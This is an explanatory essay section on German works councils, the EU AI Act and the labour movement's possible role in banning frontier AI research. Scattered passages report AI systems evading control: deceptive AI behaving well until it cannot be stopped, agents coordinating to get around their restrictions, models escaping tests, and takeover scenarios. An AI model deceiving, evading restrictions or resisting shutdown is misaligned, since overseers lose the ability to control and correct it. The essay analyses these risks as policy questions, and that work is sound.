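The best recent evidence on councils and automation concerns industrial robots. In *Organized Labor Versus Robots*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) studied 17,721 production workers at 718 German plants, some of which installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They matched each worker at a plant that adopted robots with a similar worker at a plant that did not. They did this separately for plants with and without councils, then compared the results.

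For example, suppose that three years after the robots arrive, 92% of workers at plants with councils still work there, compared with 88% at similar plants without robots. If the figure is 88% for both kinds of plant where there is no council, the estimated effect of having a council is

(92 − 88) − (88 − 88) = 4 percentage points

The researchers found an effect of about that size, which is substantial given that only about 12% of workers left their plants within three years. Councils also raised the employment rate of workers aged 55 and over by about 2 percentage points, and the wages of the most vulnerable workers by about 3.5%, mainly by preventing pay cuts. Plants with councils trained a larger share of their workers. The gap grew from about 5 percentage points to 15 while the plants were installing the robots, then shrank back to 5.

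Works councils made a difference to who kept their jobs only where workers were easy to replace. Where labour was scarce, plants without councils kept their workers at similar rates. The law apparently protected people when their bargaining power was weak, which is some evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people lose influence when institutions stop needing them. But these employers still needed workers, even if they could easily replace any one of them. The finding does not show that the protection would survive if AI could do nearly all the work, or if politicians no longer needed workers' support to keep the law in force.

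The study has other limits. Plants do not get councils at random, and those that have them tend to be larger, more productive and better paying. The researchers allowed for many such differences, but plants with councils may also have better managers, who would have protected workers anyway. Robots that weld car doors may also affect jobs quite differently from chatbots that draft letters.

Findings are mixed on whether works councils discourage new technology. Findeisen and colleagues found that plants with councils were no less likely to adopt robots, bought better ones and had faster productivity growth afterwards. But *Do German works councils counter or foster the implementation of digital technologies* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2019), which used data from 2016, found less digital technology in workplaces with councils. The pattern reversed where many employees did physically demanding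 work, perhaps because technology could relieve them of the hardest tasks. Councils may therefore have more influence over which technology a company buys than over how much it buys.

Employee seats on company boards don't seem to discourage investment either. Findeisen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Simon Jäger and others, which found that these seats could increase investment. That study had a stronger design because it compared companies founded shortly before and after a 1994 reform that ended compulsory employee seats for some new companies.

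There is little evidence on AI itself. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a project on German works councils that runs until September 2028, describes the role of workers' representatives in AI adoption as largely unstudied.

### How councils use their rights

Many councils don't get the early involvement that the law provides for. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026), in *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt*, surveyed managers at 385 workplaces in 2024 and 440 in 2025, all with councils and at least 50 employees. They also interviewed more than 220 councils each year. In the 2025 survey, 53% of councils said management regularly involved them when it introduced new technology, but only 35% said this happened during planning, when companies make many of the important design decisions.

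Only 17% of works councils had used their right to an outside expert on AI. Employers have to pay for the expert, which may be one reason 28% of councils reported disputes over what counts as AI. Among councils at workplaces using AI, the share that felt they had enough outside advice fell from 47% to 33% in a year, probably because companies were introducing AI faster than councils could find specialists to assess it.

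The number of workplaces where the works council had negotiated a specific AI agreement rose from 4 to 31 between the two surveys. The surveys covered partly different workplaces, but the number also rose from 2 to 12 among the 160 that took part in both. The surveys don't show how strict these agreements are, and only 13% of the councils had one in 2025.

### The EU's duty to inform workers

Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act also requires employers to inform workers' representatives and affected employees before using a *high-risk* AI system at work. High-risk systems include software that selects job applicants, helps decide on promotions or dismissals, or monitors and evaluates performance. Covington notes that employers can be fined for breaking this rule.

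The duty was due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's rules on such systems to 2 December 2027. Until then, an employer could install AI that rates its staff without telling them and not breach Article 26(7), though other laws may still require the employer to tell them.

In German workplaces with councils, the new duty will add little, since section 90 already requires earlier information on a wider range of AI. It should matter more in workplaces without a council, where employers will have to inform employees directly, though it won't give those employees a right to refuse.

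### Whether councils slow companies down

dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026) reported in September that German employers wanted to restrict and speed up works councils' involvement in certain cases, so that companies could act more freely in a crisis or a restructuring. In Rhein-Zeitung's *IG Metall* (2026), the metalworkers' union replied that councils protect employees' health and rights and need more power.

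Supporters of councils also argue that early consultation prevents expensive failures. Whether it saves money overall depends on how long the talks delay a project and how much they reduce the risk of failure. Suppose, as an invented example, that new software would save a company €100,000 a month and talks with the council delay it by four months, at a cost of €400,000. If a failed project costs €2 million, the delay pays for itself only if the talks reduce the chance of failure by at least 20 percentage points. But talks held while the company is still planning may cause hardly any delay, so even a small reduction in risk could justify them.

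Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's survey gives the argument some indirect support. Where management involved the council, it was more likely to involve employees too, and employees were more willing to accept AI. But good relations between managers and staff could explain both findings. Some companies had abandoned AI after a trial, including 21 that had tried it in personnel work. The researchers attributed such failures to excessive expectations and did not compare failure rates with and without early consultation. The employers' complaint is most convincing when a council joins late and a dispute goes to the conciliation board, but in such cases the employer has often failed to consult early enough.

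The government wants to make it easier and faster to introduce AI while preserving co-determination, and it expects employers and unions to propose how. In December 2026 the two sides agreed on a joint position on the economic opportunities of AI but not on the role of co-determination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026). A month earlier, the labour minister had drafted a law that would strengthen co-determination but weaken employees' protection against fixed-term contracts, as Schulze (2026) reports in *Der Minister gibt, der Minister nimmt*.

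### Beyond the councils' reach

Most German workplaces have no works council, because the law lets employees elect one but leaves it to them to start the process. Findeisen and colleagues report that 41% of workers had a council in 2015. The share was 89% in workplaces with more than 500 employees, but 9% in those with five to 50. Most workplaces are small, so roughly nine in ten of those that could have a council do not.

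Companies can also move decisions outside the jurisdiction of local works councils. Participants interviewed for *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management* (2026) described companies doing this with personnel functions. Because councils negotiate separately, a company with strict rules may also have to compete with one that has none. Klengel (2026), in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, argues for a similar reason that standards above the level of the individual company are essential. Klengel directs a labour law institute linked to the unions that would negotiate many of those standards.

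Councils have even less influence over frontier AI. If a frontier developer had a council in Germany, the council could delay an internal coding agent that recorded what each engineer did, but it could not stop the company from training a more powerful model. Even in a dispute over the agent, the law requires the conciliation board to consider the interests of the workplace and its employees, and does not mention danger to anyone else.

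## The proposal to win an AI ban through the labour movement

A works council can delay software in one workplace, and a union contract can make it expensive to replace people, but neither affects how fast AI companies train new models. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) argue in *Automation and its Discontents* that if AI takes jobs quickly enough, labour movements around the world could force governments to ban research on the most powerful systems. The workers would be protecting their livelihoods, but the ban would also lower the risk of human extinction.

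### Accidents as warnings

The proposal is a reply to three philosophers. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity could survive AI. Scientific barriers might keep AI systems from becoming powerful enough to destroy us, or humanity might ban the research. If very powerful systems do appear, they might have no goal that leads them to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones that do. A catastrophe happens only if all four protections fail. In one of the paper's examples, they have a 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chance of working, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. The chance of catastrophe is then

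0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%

Safety research can improve the last two protections, but it may make a ban less likely, because people rarely ban a technology that has not visibly hurt anyone. If better monitoring raised the chance of catching dangerous systems from 40% to 45%, but prevented so many accidents that the chance of a ban fell from 20% to 10%, the chance of catastrophe would rise to 22.3%. If the chance of a ban fell only to 15%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 21.0%. Nobody knows the real figures, so we can't tell whether preventing accidents would backfire.

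Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody stops developers from building stronger systems, and in 2040 one of them gets past the device and destroys humanity. They recommend *accident leveraging*, which means working to turn any accident or near-accident into a ban. For this to work, the accident would have to be frightening but survivable, clearly the fault of an AI system, and hard to blame on a flaw that engineers could easily fix. Even deadly accidents often don't lead to bans. Car crashes, for example, kill more than a million people a year, and cars keep getting bigger.

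Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that such a convenient accident will happen. A company could dismiss a small accident as a glitch, and a large one might come too late. A deceptive AI system might also give no warning at all, behaving well until nobody could stop it. They think mass unemployment would be much harder to explain away.

### From lost jobs to a ban

Their argument has four steps:

1. AI replaces workers faster than they can find or train for other jobs.
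2. Workers who have lost their jobs, or expect to, organise across borders.
3. Their movement makes governments agree on a ban on frontier research and enforce it.
4. The ban keeps AI below the level at which it could threaten human survival.

The second step depends on AI replacing people quickly. If it happens gradually, some find work in new industries, governments calm the rest with small concessions, and many blame themselves for not learning new skills. A sudden shock would be easier to see as a common threat. Sterri and Skjelbred think it might even bring in small businesses and employers' organisations that AI could ruin.

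If hardship creates the movement, anything that softens or delays the hardship may weaken the movement. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion", and that in the short run this might mean supporting faster automation. It might also mean opposing labour protections, taxes on the use of AI, and a universal basic income. By this reasoning, Kaiser Permanente's protection against layoffs and the severance pay that German works councils negotiate hinder the movement for a ban and so reduce humanity's chance of survival.

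But they also say that workers might mobilise because they expect to lose their jobs, in which case nobody would have to suffer first. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike over AI in 2023, when studios had barely begun to replace them. Hardship may also make workers less likely to mobilise. Sterri and Skjelbred expect some people to give up on retraining because AI might take their next job too, and people who have given up on finding work may have little energy for politics.

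### Whether anyone may let this happen

Sterri and Skjelbred accept that their strategy is ethically dubious at best. They defend it by arguing that society normally lets companies replace workers with machines, with proper notice, because automation has made almost everyone richer in the long run. They consider their strategy much better than exploiting accidents, which they see as closer to terrorism. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they do not support causing accidents or knowingly allowing them. However, they wrote in their original paper that people who want to exploit accidents may have reason to prefer legal liability afterwards to licences beforehand, since liability would probably prevent fewer accidents.

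The defence of automation, that later benefits justify the harm to workers, does not fit the plan well because the plan is to stop AI before many of those benefits arrive. The plan would also fail if displaced workers found better jobs the next day, an outcome that a company automating its warehouse would be happy with.

A supporter could answer that the stakes justify the harm. If the strategy made a ban one percentage point more likely, and a ban cut the risk of extinction by five percentage points, it would save four million lives on average (0.01 × 0.05 × 8 billion). But both percentages are guesses, and someone could justify almost any cruelty by choosing larger ones. Cremer and Kemp wanted ordinary citizens to have a say in such decisions partly because citizens would probably reject this kind of trade.

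The strategy would also be hard to carry out in public, because workers would hardly trust allies who had campaigned against their unemployment benefits. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that AI safety supporters divide the work, so that some speed up automation while others build alliances with unions. They leave open whether anyone could keep this arrangement secret, which seems very unlikely, since they have published the plan in a journal and AI companies would gladly show it to the unions. An honest version would support workers' protections now and ask unions to back a ban in return. This version gives up very little if fear of losing work is enough to mobilise people.

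### What unrest might bring instead

Mass unemployment could increase existential risk in other ways. Sterri and Skjelbred mention that it might increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI, make wars more likely, and help authoritarian movements. An authoritarian government could ban strikes and keep its AI companies running. When English textile workers broke machines in the 1810s, the government sent troops and hanged some of the workers, and the machines stayed in use.

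Sterri and Skjelbred reply that a coalition to slow automation would be hard to build before workers feel threatened. They add that businesses have adopted AI slowly, so there is probably room for much more automation before society descends into chaos. But slow adoption so far isn't evidence of how much unemployment a democracy can survive, and nobody would be able to halt automation at just the right point.

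Cappelen and colleagues doubt that unrest would produce a lasting ban even if democracy survived. They know of no good example of labour unrest permanently ending automation in an industry, though unrest has often delayed it. Their nearest example is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. This is a weak precedent for a ban won by workers, because by most accounts station owners lobbied for the 1949 law to stop a cheaper self-service rival.

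They also point out that angry workers in one country have little influence over another. If Europe banned AI development, the United States and China could carry on and grow faster. Sterri and Skjelbred expect workers to coordinate once unemployment rises everywhere, or once workers in countries where it rises more slowly see it coming. Such coordination is hard to imagine in China, where the only legal union federation answers to the Communist Party. But the movement might not need to win everywhere. A few countries control the supply of advanced chips, and a ban in those countries combined with export controls could slow the others considerably.

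Rapid automation might also make a ban harder, because removing AI becomes more expensive as more companies rely on it. Cappelen and colleagues say they don't know whether this effect would outweigh the extra public support for a ban. A ban that froze AI at its current level would avoid much of this problem, since companies could keep the systems they already had.

### Whether the danger would come first

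A company can test a new model as soon as training ends, but a hospital that wants to replace staff with the model must first sign contracts, satisfy regulators and reorganise its work. Suppose AI becomes able to do half of a country's jobs, and employers replace those workers at a steady rate over ten years. After two years, only a tenth of all jobs would be gone, and developers would have spent that time building stronger models.

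Sterri and Skjelbred answer that AI companies need enormous investments, and that investors will stop paying unless each generation of products makes money. They therefore expect rapid automation before AI can threaten human survival. But investors pay for the profits they expect, and they have already financed several generations of models without any wave of mass unemployment. Developers can also earn money from tools that help workers without replacing them, and they can use their most capable models for their own research before selling them to anyone. Sterri and Skjelbred cite slow adoption as evidence that there is room for more automation, but slow adoption also makes it more likely that AI will threaten human survival before rapid automation happens.

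Neither AI that could escape human control nor job losses from AI had clearly arrived by late 2026. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports the International AI Safety Report's judgement that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. Workers' share of US income had fallen, but mostly before companies had chatbots to deploy. If job losses come too late, the campaign for a ban would have to rely on workers' fear of them.

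### What unions have asked for

In April 2026 the leaders of several large American unions joined Senator Bernie Sanders at a press conference on AI. Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* lists among them Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO (a federation of 65 unions with nearly 15 million members), Shawn Fain of the car workers' union, and Randi Weingarten and Becky Pringle of the two main teachers' unions. Sanders wanted Congress to pause the construction of AI data centres. He asked how anyone could put millions of people out of work without planning for what would happen to them.

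The union leaders mostly talked about jobs and who would benefit from AI. Fain compared AI to the North American Free Trade Agreement, which many people blame for the loss of American factory jobs. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* reports that he also wanted a fair share of the profits and had been pressing for a 32-hour week. Shuler came closest to the concerns of AI safety groups when she called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous". Neither account mentions anyone demanding a ban on frontier research.

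The unions stood beside Sanders but were divided over his pause. Truthout (2026) reports that unions of nurses, professors and flight attendants supported his bill, but that Shuler said in June that a moratorium was not the way to get guardrails on AI. The electricians' union asked its members to lobby against any ban on data centres because the centres provide well-paid union jobs. The building unions, which represent more than three million workers, have been among the strongest supporters of data centres, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*. Sanders's chief political adviser replied that a short burst of construction work was not worth the loss of many long-term jobs.

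In September Sanders went much further, proposing with Representative Greg Casar a permanent ban on *superintelligence* and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. They cited recent cases in which AI systems had escaped human control, including one in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents coordinated to get around their restrictions and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, does not mention job losses or name any union as a supporter.

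| 2026 | Who | Demand | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, with some unions | Pause data centre construction | Jobs, energy, safety and privacy |
| April | Union leaders, beside Sanders | Guardrails and a fair share of the gains | Jobs and workers' rights |
| June | AFL-CIO leaders | Guardrails without a moratorium | Jobs, including construction jobs |
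| September | Sanders and Casar | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Loss of control |

At least one union leader has also begun to talk about extinction. Earlier in 2026, Weingarten wrote in *The Race Around AI* that she was not calling for a ban on AI. In September she said that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. No sudden wave of job losses had occurred in between, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had escaped from tests. This fits Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's argument better than Sterri and Skjelbred's, since near-accidents seem to have prompted the most ambitious proposal so far. But a bill is still far from a ban, and President Trump had rejected even a slowdown.

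### Research and deployment

A movement that wants to save jobs may have no reason to ask for a ban on research. The Teamsters' president has called for a safety driver in every robotaxi, which would protect driving jobs but leave developers free to train any model they like. The Economic Policy Institute's *Forty organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation*, a letter that the AFL-CIO's technology institute helped write, also focuses on how employers use AI.

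Sterri and Skjelbred think banning only the deployment of AI would be dangerous. Investors could keep paying for research while they waited for the ban to end, and companies might then release much more powerful systems all at once. So the strategy fails unless workers demand more than they need to protect their jobs for now. Sterri and Skjelbred expect workers to conclude that freezing AI is the safest way to keep their jobs, but a union might well prefer a smaller demand that it can win. Suppose it has a 10% chance of winning a research ban that would save 100,000 jobs, and a 50% chance of winning staffing rules that would save 60,000. Demanding the ban would save 10,000 jobs on average, while demanding the staffing rules would save 30,000.

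The data centre bill falls somewhere in between. A shortage of computers would slow both research and deployment, but Gizmodo reports that the pause would end once Congress passed laws meeting certain conditions, including government approval of AI systems before release, policies to prevent job displacement, and a share of the economic gains for the public. Developers could presumably then resume building even if nobody had solved alignment.

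*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would cover research directly because it bans development as well as deployment. It defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed people's cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. The first half of this definition would also cover AI that could replace most office workers, so unions could support the bill to protect jobs and safety groups could support it to prevent extinction. However, "a broad range of tasks" is vague, and companies would surely argue over what it covers. The penalties are severe, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

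### Whether unions and safety groups are natural allies

Many people on the political left regard extinction warnings as a distraction or advertising for AI companies. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) quotes the socialist writer Richard Seymour, who called AI risk "100 percent bullshit". Others would rather discuss surveillance, energy use and the treatment of data workers in poorer countries. The article argues that false alarms don't prove there is no danger, and calls for unions and government regulation to confront the risk together.

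The alliance can also cause disputes over who else belongs to it. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, invited both Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon to a "Pro-Human Assembly" in September. World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) accused Shuler and Weingarten, who also took part, of allying with the fascist right. The attack is partisan, but a movement that needs both the left and the right could easily split over other issues.

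AI safety supporters have doubts about unions too. In *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, an online discussion mostly about organising inside AI companies, one participant compared unions to those in the fossil fuel industry, which defend their members' jobs even when the public would benefit from fewer of them. Another replied that workers have less reason than managers to take risks, because the companies that managers run keep most of the profits from powerful AI while everybody shares the danger. Both can be right about different workers, since an electrician who builds data centres gains from the AI boom while a call-centre worker may lose a job to it.

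In 2025 Weingarten's union accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for a centre that trains teachers to use AI. Some members complained to Truthout that their leaders had agreed to this without an informed debate. Weingarten still warns about extinction, but the union could lose this funding if it campaigns against the companies.

Even willing unions may not stay powerful for long. The labour journalist Hamilton Nolan argues that AI is shrinking the part of the economy where unions can help anyone. *Let's Not Confuse Labor's Problems with White-Collar AI Doomerism* (Fong, 2026) argues that this is exaggerated. Professional and related jobs make up 25.7% of US employment, and 14.7% of the people in them belong to unions. If AI eliminated 30% of these jobs, unions would lose 1.65 million members, and the share of workers in unions would fall from 10% to 8.9%.

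The membership estimate is reasonable, but membership is a poor measure of leverage. The same assumptions imply that about 11 million people would lose their jobs, and many of those who kept theirs would be easier to replace. Kulveit and colleagues describe this problem, which is especially serious for a strategy of waiting for job losses to make people angry. Suppose the share of remaining workers willing to strike equals the share of work that AI has taken over. When AI does 10% of the work, 10% of the remaining workers strike and stop 9% of all work. When AI does 50%, strikers stop 25%. When AI does 90%, 90% of the remaining workers strike, but they again stop only 9%.

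People without jobs could not strike, but they could still vote for a ban as long as elections mattered. Unions would still have a better chance if they organised before most of the damage was done. Electricians and builders are in the strongest position because AI companies can't expand without them, but they also have the most to lose from a pause. Their unions might be more willing to support one if the government guaranteed their members other work, such as rebuilding the electricity grid.
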